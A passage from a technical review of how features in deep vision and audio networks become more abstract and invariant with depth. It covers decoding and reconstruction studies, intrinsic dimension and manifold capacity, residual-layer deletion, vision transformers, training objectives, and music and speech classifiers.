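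Information about position has become easier to read in later layers, although they can't contain more of it than the pixels do. A small example shows how invariance can contribute to this. Suppose an object covers a single pixel at position p on a grey background. Grey pixels have the value 0, and the object is equally often bright (+1) or dark (−1). A weighted sum of the pixels gives the weight w(p) for a bright object and −w(p) for a dark one, which average to zero at every position. The best linear estimate therefore ignores the pixels and always guesses the average position. But if the next layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for each pixel value x, the object produces a 1 in either case, and setting each weight to its pixel's position gives p exactly.

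In this example, the layer made position readable by becoming invariant to contrast. A real object's position is harder to read because its colours, its shape and the background all affect the pixels. Features that still respond to the object when these vary could help a decoder locate it, for the same reason they help a classifier identify it.

Other studies have found similar information in networks trained only to classify. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* reports that such networks develop representations of object location. *Representation of Object Depth with the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* reports that artificial networks also encode how far away an object is. A small nearby ball and a large distant one can cover the same pixels, and the early layers mix size with distance. Later layers increasingly separate the two, while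 the object's identity becomes easier to decode. The predicted distances matched the true ones much better for distant objects (a correlation of 0.57) than for near ones (0.23).

The orientation of stripes, which first-layer filters detect, can still be partly recovered near the output. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, tested several ImageNet-trained networks on two striped patterns tilted in opposite directions. In the next-to-last layer, units that responded to faces, bodies and other objects distinguished the two patterns better than units that responded to only one of these categories. The average difference between a unit's two responses was 0.18 for the broadly responsive units and 0.14 for the specialised ones. This shows that orientation information reaches the layer, but not that it is easier to read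 there than in earlier layers.

The last block of ResNet-50 still has a 7×7 grid of positions, with neighbouring units 32 input pixels apart, so a decoder that receives the whole grid can roughly locate an object from where its features are strongest. Averaging each feature map over its positions removes the grid. A decoder trained on the averages, like the probes of Alain and Bengio, may therefore fail to find a position that the layer encodes clearly.

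### Reconstructing the image

A decoder for position tests one property that a researcher has chosen. Reconstruction tries to recover the whole image. In 2015, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi started with a layer's responses φ₀ to a photograph and used gradient descent to find an image x that produces nearly the same responses, by minimising

‖φ(x) − φ₀‖² + λ·R(x).

R(x) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and λ sets the term's weight. Without this term, many solutions would be full of noise. Feather and colleagues later used a similar search to make model metamers.

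Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a second network to reconstruct a photograph from the first network's responses to it. They could recover the image's colours and rough contours even from the highest layers. Discussing this research, Alain and Bengio emphasise how much detail the fully connected layers have discarded. The two descriptions are compatible, because a blurred picture can have the right colours in the right places and lack fine detail.

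The blur in a reconstruction gives some evidence of what a layer encodes, because a decoder trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of all the photographs that fit the layer's responses. If the layer no longer encoded whether a ball was on the left or the right, the reconstruction would show a faint ball on both sides. A single blurred ball in the right place therefore suggests that the layer encodes the ball's position, but only approximately.

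Colours are weaker evidence of what the layer holds, because the decoder also learns what photographs usually look like. It could correctly colour the ground under a cow green even if the layer held only the information that a cow was present. Finding out how much more the layer holds would require comparing the result with that of a decoder given only the class.

### Networks that discard nothing

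Ordinary networks lose some information at every ReLU and pooling step, so it is natural to ask whether they need to. In 2018, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues published i-RevNet, a network that loses none until its final step. Each block divides its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = b and b′ = a + F(b),

where F can contain any convolutions and ReLUs. To reverse the block, one sets b = a′ and subtracts F(a′) from b′, which gives a. For example, let a = 3, b = 2 and F(b) = 5 × ReLU(b − 1). The output is (2, 8). Reversing it gives b = 2 and a = 8 − F(2) = 8 − 5 = 3. F doesn't have to be reversible, because the network only ever adds its result to something and can calculate the same result again to subtract it.

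Stride would normally discard values, so i-RevNet shrinks its feature maps by rearranging values instead. It moves the four values in each 2×2 patch to a single position across four smaller maps. It loses information only after the last block, when it averages over positions and projects the result onto the class scores.

i-RevNet classifies ImageNet photographs about as well as similar networks that are not invertible. A network can therefore reach this accuracy without discarding an object's position, or anything else, in its hidden layers. This doesn't show that ordinary networks keep everything. It does show that good classification is not evidence that a network has thrown irrelevant information away.

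An invertible layer can't be exactly invariant to a shift that changes the image, because two different images never produce identical responses across the whole layer. Single units can still be invariant, and the whole layer's responses to the two images can be very similar. Invariance can grow in such a network only through changes in the relative sizes of the differences between images.

### How many directions the responses vary in

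If depth changes how a layer's responses are arranged more than what they contain, geometric measurements should show it. A layer's responses to an image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. For a layer of ResNet-152, this space can have hundreds of thousands of axes, but the points don't fill it. Their intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. For example, a curved sheet of paper in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although describing its points takes three coordinates.

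One can estimate this number from distances alone. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and assume that the points nearby are evenly spread. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball with a radius m times smaller has m^d times less volume, so

P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m^(−d).

The median ratio is 2^(1/d):

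| Intrinsic dimension d | Median of r₂/r₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 1.035 |
| 100 | 1.007 |

The estimate of d is the value that best fits the observed ratios.

Alessio Ansuini and colleagues applied this method to AlexNet, VGG networks and ResNets, using 3,500 ImageNet photographs. The intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and then fell, usually reaching its lowest value at the output. Doimo repeated the measurement on a ResNet-152 in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis completed in 2022, using 90,000 photographs and a version of the method that is less sensitive to noise. The dimension peaked at layer 34 and fell to about 20 at the output. Before training, the dimension had no such peak and fell from 45 after the first convolution to 18. The peak formed within the first 13 of 90 passes through the training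 data.

The measured dimension can rise even though a layer can't add new ways for images to vary, because the method measures the data at a particular scale. A strip of paper ten metres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide looks like a line if the measured points are centimetres apart. Stretching its width would make it look two-dimensional, and squeezing it again would make it look like a line, although neither adds or removes a direction.

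Early layers may cause the rise by reducing differences that dominate the raw pixels. In Doimo's ResNet-152, the input images formed two main groups, roughly light and dark, and this division disappeared within the first 34 layers. When brightness is less dominant, many other properties can affect which images are close together.

Ansuini and colleagues also found that networks with a lower intrinsic dimension at the output were more accurate. Doimo found only a very weak relation of this kind across the classes within one network. The dimension of single classes at the output of ResNet-152 ranged from 13 to 29, with an average of 19. Images of a class therefore still vary in many independent ways at the end of the network. The measurement doesn't identify these ways, but they could include properties such as pose.

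### Room to separate categories

Low intrinsic dimension alone doesn't make categories easy to separate, because the points for cats and dogs could lie on a smooth but tangled surface. Uri Cohen and colleagues (2020) therefore measured separability directly. They call a layer's set of responses to all images of one category that category's manifold. Suppose a layer has N units and we randomly split P categories into two groups. The layer's capacity is the largest P/N at which a flat boundary can still separate the two groups for most such splits, with every manifold entirely on the correct side.

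If each manifold were a single point, the capacity would be 2, a classic result for points in random positions. Variation within the categories lowers it. Suppose each manifold extends without limit in D random directions. The boundary then has to run parallel to all P × D of these directions, which leaves N − PD dimensions for separating P points. The limit for points gives P = 2(N − PD), so

capacity = P/N = 2/(1 + 2D).

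For a layer with 4,096 units, this means:

| Directions of variation D | Capacity | Separable categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 6 | 0.154 | 630 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 41 |

Real manifolds are finite in size, so their capacity also depends on their radius relative to the distances between their centres. Cohen and colleagues found that capacity increased through the layers of several convolutional architectures. The manifolds became smaller and had fewer dimensions, and their positions became less correlated.

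A layer can separate object categories and still keep information about each object's position, size and angle in space. These properties can be described by six numbers, two for position, one for size and three for angle. If the layer represented each number along its own direction, a linear regression could recover all six, and a linear classifier could separate 630 categories without using those directions.

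Raw pixels use far more directions to represent the same properties. For example, a bright dot that can appear at 100 positions varies only in position, but each position activates a different pixel, and each pixel is a separate axis. A later layer that replaced these 100 axes with a single axis for position would still represent exactly where the dot is, and would make categories much easier to separate.

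### When images of a class come together

Capacity tests whether a boundary exists between categories, but images of one class can lie on the correct side of a boundary and still be far apart. Doimo measured how they group together, using 300 photographs from each of 300 ImageNet classes. For every photograph, he found the 30 others whose responses were closest to its own and counted how many belonged to the same class. In ResNet-152, the average share rose very late:

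| Layer | Share of neighbours from the same class |
|---|---|
| 142 | 0.10 |
| 145 | 0.2 |
| 148 | 0.5 |
| 151 | 0.7 |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 |

For most of the network before layer 142, an image's neighbours changed slowly, and replacing half of them took 20 to 30 layers. At layer 34, where the intrinsic dimension peaked, the same few images were close to almost all the others. One was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. These images were mostly very simple, such as a dot or blob on a plain background.

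Doimo also looked for clusters without using the class labels, by finding regions where the points were especially dense. At layer 34 there was only one cluster. By layer 97 there were two large ones, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of man-made objects. These two still contained 97 per cent of the images at layer 142. They then split into groups such as insects, birds, ships and buildings, and finally into clusters that mostly held a single class. Similar animals remained close together at the output, so a tree built from the distances between clusters resembled a biological family tree.

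The share of same-class neighbours also rose late in other convolutional networks, and in deeper ones the rise was sharper and closer to the output. The share reached 0.80 in VGG-19 but 0.37 in AlexNet. Clusters formed more gradually in a vision transformer. All the photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the clusters may be tighter than they would be for new images.

A sudden change near the output seems to contradict the steady improvement that Alain and Bengio found. But when Doimo trained linear probes on the same ResNet-152, their accuracy also rose almost steadily with depth. The two methods measure different things. Suppose one response is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, and 100 other responses vary independently of the animal, each with a variance of 1. A probe can ignore the 100 and classify perfectly. Distances include all of them:

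| | Average squared distance, same animal | Average squared distance, different animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 200 | 201 |
| The 100 other responses divided by 10 | 2 | 3 |

In the first row, the difference of 1 is tiny compared with the random variation between pairs (standard deviation about 28), so an image of a cat has nearly as many dogs as cats among its neighbours. In the second row, the standard deviation is only about 0.28, so nearly all of the image's neighbours are cats.

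The probe is equally accurate in both rows, and the layer holds the same information about everything else. If one of the 100 responses encodes the animal's position, a decoder can still read the position after the change by giving that response ten times more weight. However, the layer has become far more invariant to position as measured by distances.

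## Comparing architectures and training objectives

Most of the networks described so far are convolutional and learned to classify photographs. Their features could become more abstract with depth because of convolution, because of the class labels, or for some other reason. To find out, researchers vary the training objective while keeping the architecture the same, and vice versa. Experiments on very deep networks also raise the question of whether each layer adds a level to the hierarchy at all.

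### Deleting and reordering layers

A ResNet consists of blocks, usually with two or three convolutional layers each. Every block adds its result to its own input:

y_i = y_(i−1) + f_i(y_(i−1)).

The first term reaches the output through a skip connection, which carries the input past the block's layers unchanged. If we delete a block by setting f_i to zero, the next block still receives something close to its usual input. In a network without skip connections, y_i = f_i(y_(i−1)), so deleting a layer gives the next one a kind of input it never received in training.

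Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted parts of a 15-layer VGG network and a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, both trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining them. Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block of the ResNet usually had no noticeable effect, though accuracy fell modestly when the block was one of those that downsample the feature maps.

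The intact ResNet had an error rate of about 6 per cent. With 10 random blocks deleted, the error was about 20 per cent, and with 20 deleted, performance dropped severely. The error also rose gradually as Veit and colleagues swapped more pairs of blocks. They could swap only blocks whose feature maps had the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a late block could replace a very early one.

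They explain this tolerance by counting routes through the network. For two blocks, the equation expands to

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)).

A signal can pass through or skip each block, so n blocks provide 2^n routes. Most routes in the 54-block network pass through about 27 blocks, but nearly all the gradient in training came from routes through only 5 to 17. Short routes are more likely to survive when blocks are deleted. Deleting 10 blocks leaves 34 per cent of the routes that use 5 blocks, 1.5 per cent of those that use 17 and 0.04 per cent of those that use 27. Veit and colleagues also trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, and its error rate was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for ordinary training.

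### Many layers, one representation

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) offer a different explanation in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They call the blocks between two downsampling steps a stage, and propose that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others improve it. Suppose a unit's response to an image is 6 after the first block, and the next three blocks add 2, 1 and 0.5, giving 9.5. Without the block that adds 1, the result might be 8.5. The next stage would receive a slightly worse estimate of the same feature, which would disrupt it much less than receiving a different feature.

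If a_k is a unit's response after block k and A is the value that the stage is approaching, the proposal requires

E[a_k − A] = 0,

where E is the average over images. The estimates can be wrong for single images but must be right on average. Greff and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, but the fourth stage underestimated the final values. The spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each stage. This is weaker evidence, because later blocks have fewer changes still to come and would be closer to the stage's final output even if they weren't refining anything.

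Greff and colleagues also discuss pictures of what one unit responded to in three successive blocks. In the first block, six of the nine image patches that activated it most showed shiny highlights and three showed light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights, so the unit had become more selective while still responding mainly to the same feature.

Early blocks fit this description less well. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) measured the size of each block's update relative to its input. In two ResNets without convolutions between their stages, the first few blocks made large changes, up to twice the size of the input, and deleting the first block ruined the network's performance. Most later blocks made small changes, and deleting them had little effect. The contrast was milder in a standard 110-layer ResNet,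 where convolutions between the stages can build some of the new features.

A short calculation shows why small updates tend to be refinements. If h is a block's input and F(h) its update, then for small updates

loss(h + F(h)) ≈ loss(h) + F(h) · ∇loss(h).

Training lowers the loss, so it favours updates in each block that point against the gradient and move the responses towards the correct answer. Jastrzębski and colleagues confirmed that the updates pointed this way on average in every block, and most strongly in the later ones.

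Greff and colleagues expected features to stay at one level of abstraction within a stage and to jump between stages. Doimo's measurements on ResNet-152 only partly fit this. The late rise in the share of neighbours from the same class occurred in the last stage, but mostly in the two ordinary blocks after the downsampling block. Those two blocks may still have been refining existing features, since strengthening the ones that distinguish classes would be enough to bring images of the same class closer together.

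The deletion experiments are therefore evidence against a hierarchy with one level per layer, but not against features becoming more abstract with depth. Alain and Bengio's probes became more accurate at almost every block of a ResNet-50, as would be expected if many small refinements gradually made the classes easier to separate.

### Which images a layer treats as similar

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compares four large networks. ConvNeXt is convolutional. ViT, DINOv2 and iGPT are transformers, which divide an image into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. ConvNeXt and ViT were trained to classify ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 was trained without labels to produce matching outputs for differently altered copies of an image, and iGPT was trained to predict each pixel from the pixels before it.

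To compare two layers A and B, they found each image's nearest neighbour according to its responses in A, and checked where that neighbour ranked in B. The information imbalance is

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A),

where N is the number of images, here 10,000. If the nearest neighbour in A is always the nearest in B as well, its rank is 1 and Δ is 0.0002. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about 5,000 and Δ is about 1.

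How well one representation predicts another depends on the direction. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* with the example B = A². Images with the values 3 and 3.01 in A have the values 9 and about 9.06 in B, so they remain neighbours. Images with the values 3 and −3 are far apart in A but have the same value in B. A predicts B better than B predicts A because squaring removes the sign. A layer that becomes invariant to a property of its input can produce a similar asymmetry.

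Layers at similar relative depths usually predicted each other best, even in different networks, except in iGPT, whose layers were all very similar to one another. DINOv2's late layers were hard to predict from the other networks, with values from above 0.4 up to 0.92, where higher values mean worse prediction. A late DINOv2 layer predicted ViT's layers better, with values of 0.4 or less. This suggests that DINOv2's late layers hold information that the other networks lack.

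To find out what that information might be, Mahaut and Baroni measured three low-level properties in 2,000 photographs: the density of edges, the warmth of the colours and the roughness of the texture. For each property, they formed three groups, made up of the 100 images with the highest values, 100 from the middle and the 100 with the lowest. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared one of these nine groups with it. Random neighbours would share a group 15.2 per cent of the time. In a separate test, they used photographs that several people had named, and measured how many names an image shared with its neighbours.

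| Network | Neighbours with a shared low-level property | Neighbours with shared names |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Over 48% early, much lower late | Increase with depth |
| ViT | Over 48% early, much lower late | Increase with depth |
| DINOv2 | Over 48% early, still high late | Increase with depth |
| iGPT | Over 48% early, 51% in the middle, slightly lower late | Few, with a peak in the middle |

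Low-level similarity declined in both ConvNeXt and ViT, which have different architectures but the same objective. It persisted in DINOv2 and iGPT, which have the same general architecture as ViT but different objectives. The difference is therefore more likely due to the objective than the architecture, although the networks also differ in size and training data. The DINOv2 results also show that neighbours can become more alike in meaning without becoming less alike in colour and texture.

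Mahaut and Baroni conclude that classifiers discard low-level information. Their test supports a weaker conclusion, because a decoder may still recover a property that hardly affects which images are neighbours.

ConvNeXt also changed irregularly from layer to layer. Measured against a middle layer, its information imbalance was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 again at layer 7. The accuracy of linear probes for single classes was also irregular. In an extreme example, it reached 100 per cent early in the network, dropped to 50 per cent for a few layers and then repeatedly jumped back up. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, and the test used a tenth of them, so a few images could cause such jumps. But the transformers had smoother results in the same test, so small samples don't explain the difference between the networks. In ConvNeXt, probes that distinguished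 all the classes of other image collections improved much more smoothly than the single-class probes.

Mahaut and Baroni suggest that convolution causes the irregularity, because each unit can combine only nearby responses. Training evidently contributes too, since ConvNeXt networks trained without labels changed much more smoothly, though still less smoothly than transformers.

### Transformers

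In a convolutional network, small receptive fields prevent the first layers from detecting large objects. A vision transformer has no such limit. It typically cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide and represents each patch by a list of numbers. An attention head then computes a new list for patch i as a weighted average over all patches,

output_i = Σ a_ij · v_j,

where v_j is computed from patch j and the weights a_ij, which add up to one, depend on the contents of the two patches. The theoretical receptive field covers the entire image from the first layer. If features still progress from simple to abstract, limited receptive fields can't be the only reason.

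Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far away each attention head's most heavily weighted patches were. In the lowest layers, some heads used mainly nearby patches and others used the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads used the whole image. These networks had been trained on about 300 million images. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet didn't develop the local heads and were much less accurate. Local processing in early layers therefore seems useful for recognising images, and transformers can learn it from enough data, while convolutional networks have it by design.

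However, the features differed. Using centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure described earlier, Raghu and colleagues found that about the first half of a ResNet's layers resembled only the first quarter of a transformer's. Among the heads in the transformer's first layer, similarity to the ResNet's early features fell steadily from the most local to the most global.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, and labelled about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand, 200 per layer. Features for colours and lines were common in early layers, and features for object parts and objects were common in later ones. The second layer of ViT had curve detectors for different orientations, like those in Inception-V1. A feature in a later layer responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

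Some features reflected the architecture. One early feature responded to L-shaped corners that lined up with the grid of patches, but not to corners split between patches. Cutting an image into patches is equivalent to applying filters with a stride equal to their width, so a small shift can change the input to every patch. Other early features responded to a particular row or column of the image. Features in the middle layers, such as one for the narrow space between two objects, were often the hardest to interpret.

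*From Colors to Classes* found a similar pattern using automatic labels from CLIP-Dissect for units in four transformers and a ResNet-50. In both architectures, colours were most prominent in the first layers, textures and materials became more common in the middle, and objects and natural things dominated later. Labels also repeated more often in early layers. In the first layer of ViT, for example, 19 units had the label "green", while most labels in late layers appeared only once or twice. The architectures differed mainly in their middle layers, where the ResNet-50 had more texture units and the transformers had more object units.

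Transformers also have skip connections, and their layers seem to refine representations in a similar way. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced the 12 layers of a DINOv2 network with a few blocks that they applied repeatedly, training them to reproduce the responses of every original layer. A linear probe classified ImageNet photographs with 84.5 per cent accuracy on the original network, 81.2 per cent with two repeated blocks and 83.0 per cent with three. Performance dropped more when the task was to label every pixel. In the original network, swapping two layers preserved accuracy if they belonged to the same group of similar layers, but made the network fail if they came from different groups.

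Some of this repetition comes from the architecture, since Jacobs and colleagues could imitate untrained transformers even more closely than trained ones. Each repeated block also received a signal indicating which layer it was replacing, so its behavior could vary slightly between repetitions.

### Separating the objective from the architecture

The training objective most clearly affects the depth at which abstraction peaks. *Layer by Layer* (2025) trained probes on every layer of five vision transformers. Accuracy on ImageNet rose through the final layers in ViT, DINOv2, BEiT and MAE, the last two of which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. Measures of invariance to altered inputs also rose steadily. In the fifth network, AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues found the same contrast using pairs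 of photographs from the same class. The representation of one photograph best predicted that of the other in the middle layers of iGPT and in the last layers of DINOv2.

A plausible explanation is that iGPT's last layers have to predict the colour of one pixel, and nearby colours are more useful for this than the name of the object. MAE also reconstructs pixels, but in a separate decoder that these analyses leave out. The peak at the end of MAE's encoder could therefore be a peak in the middle of the complete network.

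Training objectives also affect which features appear. In *From Colors to Classes*, almost half the labelled units in MAE's middle layers detected textures and materials, a higher share than in the other transformers. About a quarter of the labelled units in CLIP's late layers had labels for activities such as golf, perhaps because CLIP learned from captions, which often mention what people are doing. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tested whether networks link photographs to pictures of written words. Among networks with about a billion weights, the link appeared in the deepest layers of CLIP but not in DINOv2 or MAE. A DINOv2 network with seven billion weights did develop it, so this kind of abstraction doesn't require training with captions.

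The best layer also depends on the task. According to *DINOv3* (2025), classification accuracy improved smoothly throughout a network with seven billion parameters. Estimating distance, tracking, and matching points on three-dimensional objects worked best around layer 32 of 40, though only slightly better than at the last layer.

DINOv2's features progress from colours and textures to objects without convolution or class labels, so neither is required for this order. The training objective strongly affects how far into the network abstraction keeps increasing and whether low-level similarity persists. The architecture determines how much of the image early features can cover and affects how smoothly features change from layer to layer.

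Tolerance of position also depends on how the network produces its answer. Lin and colleagues measured very low invariance throughout a vision transformer. Raghu and colleagues found that the patches in a transformer's last layer still closely matched their original places in the image, much more so than positions in a ResNet. That transformer gathered the information for its answer in a separate vector, while the ResNet averaged over all positions. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer that averaged over its patches instead, it preserved their positions much less clearly.

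## Evidence from networks trained on sound

The experiments so far used images, in which an object usually stays the same wherever it appears. A spectrogram looks like an image, but its axes are time and frequency. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, explain that moving a pattern in time only makes the sound earlier or later, while moving it far in frequency can turn it into a different sound. Enlarging the pattern makes the sound last longer and cover more frequencies, whereas enlarging a dog in a photograph only makes the dog look closer. A network for sound may therefore need to ignore shifts in time but respond to shifts in frequency.

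### Pitch, harmonics and the frequency axis

A sung or played note consists of a fundamental frequency, which sets its pitch, and harmonics at whole-number multiples of that frequency. A note at 220 hertz has energy at 220, 440, 660 hertz and so on, and the note an octave higher has energy at 440, 880, 1,320 hertz and so on. On a linear frequency axis, these first three components move up by 220, 440 and 660 hertz, so the pattern stretches, and a filter that fits the lower note doesn't fit the higher one at any position. On a logarithmic axis, every component moves by the same distance, because log(2f) = log 2 + log f. A change of pitch is then a shift, and convolution along the frequency axis is equivariant to it. Many sound networks use the mel scale, which converts a frequency f to 2,595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700). This scale is nearly linear far below 700 hertz and nearly logarithmic far above.

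Even on the mel scale, sharing weights across frequencies may not help. In *Deep CNNs along the Time Axis with Intermap Pooling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2016) trained nine-layer networks to recognise speech in telephone conversations. A network whose filters slid along the time axis got 13.2 per cent of words wrong, compared with 14.4 per cent for one whose filters slid along the frequency axis. The researchers argue that low frequencies contain different features from high ones, so a filter that is useful in one band may be useless in another.

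Speakers still differ in pitch, so some tolerance along the frequency axis should be useful. Lee and colleagues sorted the first layer's feature maps into groups of four and passed on only the strongest response in each group, a method Tomasini and colleagues call channel pooling. After training, most groups contained the same type of filter at slightly different frequencies. Nothing in the design required this, so the network had learned which patterns to treat as equivalent. The error fell from 13.2 to 12.7 per cent. When the filters slid along the frequency axis, the same grouping raised the error slightly, to 14.7 per cent.

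The template theory also supports pooling over variants of one pattern. Evangelopoulos, Voinea and colleagues applied this idea to 20 vowel classes in *Learning An Invariant Speech Representation* (2014), using recorded vowels as templates. A linear classifier's error fell from 45.2 to 43.1 per cent with 135 groups of recordings from 118 speakers, but rose to 47.7 per cent with only 20 groups from 50 speakers, so the benefit depended on the choice of templates. Their system had a single layer, so the experiment didn't test the effect of depth.

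### A genre classifier played back as sound

In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016) trained a network to sort four-second clips from 8,000 songs into ballads, dance music and hip-hop, and followed its features through all five convolutional layers. Each of these layers had 64 filters of 3×3 cells and was followed by max pooling. The network ended with two fully connected layers, and its accuracy was 75 per cent.

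The cells of the spectrogram are 23 milliseconds apart in time and 21.5 hertz apart in frequency, so a receptive field has a duration and a frequency range:

| Layer | Published receptive field | By the recursion given earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 ms × 86 Hz | 93 ms × 86 Hz |
| 2 | 162 ms × 151 Hz | 209 ms × 194 Hz |
| 3 | 302 ms × 280 Hz | 441 ms × 409 Hz |
| 4 | 580 ms × 538 Hz | 906 ms × 840 Hz |
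| 5 | 1,137 ms × 1,270 Hz | 1,834 ms × 1,701 Hz |

The published sizes are smaller because they leave out the extra input that each pooled cell covers through the filters below it. By either measure, the growth matters more for sound than for photographs. The gap between neighbouring harmonics equals the fundamental frequency, so a first-layer filter can't cover two harmonics of a 200-hertz note, while a fifth-layer unit can cover about eight. In this network, only the later convolutional layers can detect a series of harmonics as one pattern.

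To find out what the units responded to, Choi and colleagues applied Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method to four excerpts, by Bach, Lena Park, Toy and Eminem, and turned the results back into sound. A magnitude spectrogram lacks the phases needed to rebuild a waveform, so they took the phases from the original recordings.

Many first-layer units detected or suppressed onsets, the sudden starts of sounds. Their weights change sharply along the time axis and little along the frequency axis, like the edge filter described at the beginning. Horizontal and vertical edges were common, but diagonal ones were not. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because held notes make horizontal lines and drums make vertical ones, while gliding pitches, which make diagonal lines, are relatively rare.

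In the second layer, some units were stricter onset detectors. Others picked out bass notes, fragments of melody, or the held part of a note without its onset. The third layer began to separate instruments. One unit responded to the onsets of voices and pianos but not much to hi-hats and snare drums, and another isolated the kick drum. Fourth-layer features were harder to name, and Choi and colleagues could describe the fifth-layer ones only as textures. One fifth-layer unit responded almost exclusively when strong percussion and harmonic patterns overlapped. Another was inactive for the Eminem excerpt, the only hip-hop excerpt of the four.

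Up to the third layer, this progression resembles the one from edges to something like parts in image networks. The resemblance weakens in the last convolutional layer, where listeners could not name what the units respond to, whereas viewers often can for late units in image networks. The task may explain part of this, since a ballad, unlike an object in an image, has no particular location in the spectrogram. People may also lack the vocabulary. Młynarski and McDermott (2017), in *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, remark that people have no strong intuitions about abstract structure in sound.

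The playback is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nie and colleagues later showed that deconvolution can reproduce its input in fine detail even in an untrained network, and here the phases came directly from the recording. A clear kick drum in the output is therefore partly the original kick drum. Silence during one hip-hop excerpt is too little evidence that a unit distinguishes hip-hop from other genres.

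### Changing the key, chord and instrument

To measure invariance, Choi and colleagues synthesised 224 signals by combining seven instruments, eight types of chord and four keys. For each pair of signals that differed only in key, they deconvolved every feature for both signals and correlated the resulting spectrograms. They averaged these correlations over all features and pairs to get one number per layer for changes of key, then did the same for chords and for instruments.

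Changes of instrument had the largest effect in the first layer, where changes of chord also had a large effect. The correlations for both rose with depth. Changes of key had the smallest effect across the whole network, and by the fifth layer all three correlations were similar. Choi and colleagues conclude that the late features are robust to all three changes. This makes sense for a genre classifier, because changing a ballad's key or instrument doesn't change its genre.

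The high first-layer correlation between keys is puzzling, though. The lowest key, E♭2, corresponds to about 78 hertz and the highest, G4, to about 392, so the lines in the two spectrograms are in different places. First-layer filters cover only 86 hertz and cannot match them up. The measure may depend mostly on something the signals share, such as the timing of the chords.

The correlations for chords and instruments might rise with depth for a reason other than invariance. Deconvolution spreads each late response over a large region, and broad, smooth patterns tend to correlate more than fine ones. The study has no control with an untrained copy of the network, which would have shown how much of the rise this causes. It also doesn't compare these correlations with those between unrelated sounds, as the error ratio defined earlier would. At best, the experiment suggests that invariance grows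 with depth in sound networks.

### First layers that detect chords and vowels

Choi's first-layer filters are three cells high. In many other sound networks, the first filters cover the whole frequency axis and slide only along time. *Recommending music on Spotify with deep learning* (Dieleman, 2014) describes one such network, with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Dieleman trained it on about half a million songs to predict 40 numbers derived from which users listen to which songs.

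For a selection of units, Dieleman made playlists of the ten songs that activated each one most. In the first layer, different units responded to bass drums, vibrato singing, guitar distortion, and two voices singing a major third apart. One responded to a low B♭ and sometimes to the neighbouring A, and another to major and minor A chords. The songs in these first-layer playlists came from varied genres. In the last hidden layer, units responded to styles such as gospel, deep house and Chinese pop. One responded to both unaccompanied choirs and smooth jazz, much like the polysemantic units in Inception-V1.

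The features progress from acoustic properties to categories that people recognise, as in the usual account. But a chord combines distant frequencies, and a network with small square filters would need several layers to detect it. The simplicity of the first layer's features therefore depends on the shape of its filters as well as on its position. The playlists also share a weakness with all evidence from strongest responses, because they omit the gospel songs that did not activate the gospel unit.

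Dieleman had not expected exact pitches to matter for predicting taste. One proposed explanation, which Dieleman did not test, is that later layers combine detectors for different pitches into a unit that responds to harmonic sounds at any pitch. This would be another example of "unioning over cases".

First-layer filters learned from speech also detect much more than edges. In the speech recogniser of Lee, Kim and colleagues, the filters fell into five types: narrow harmonics at low frequencies, broad harmonics at high frequencies, onsets and offsets, spots centred on one band, and diagonal lines. The spots presumably detect formants (the vocal tract resonances that distinguish vowels), and the diagonal lines presumably detect formants that change in frequency. Diagonal filters were rare in Choi's music network, so the training data evidently affect which edges a network learns.

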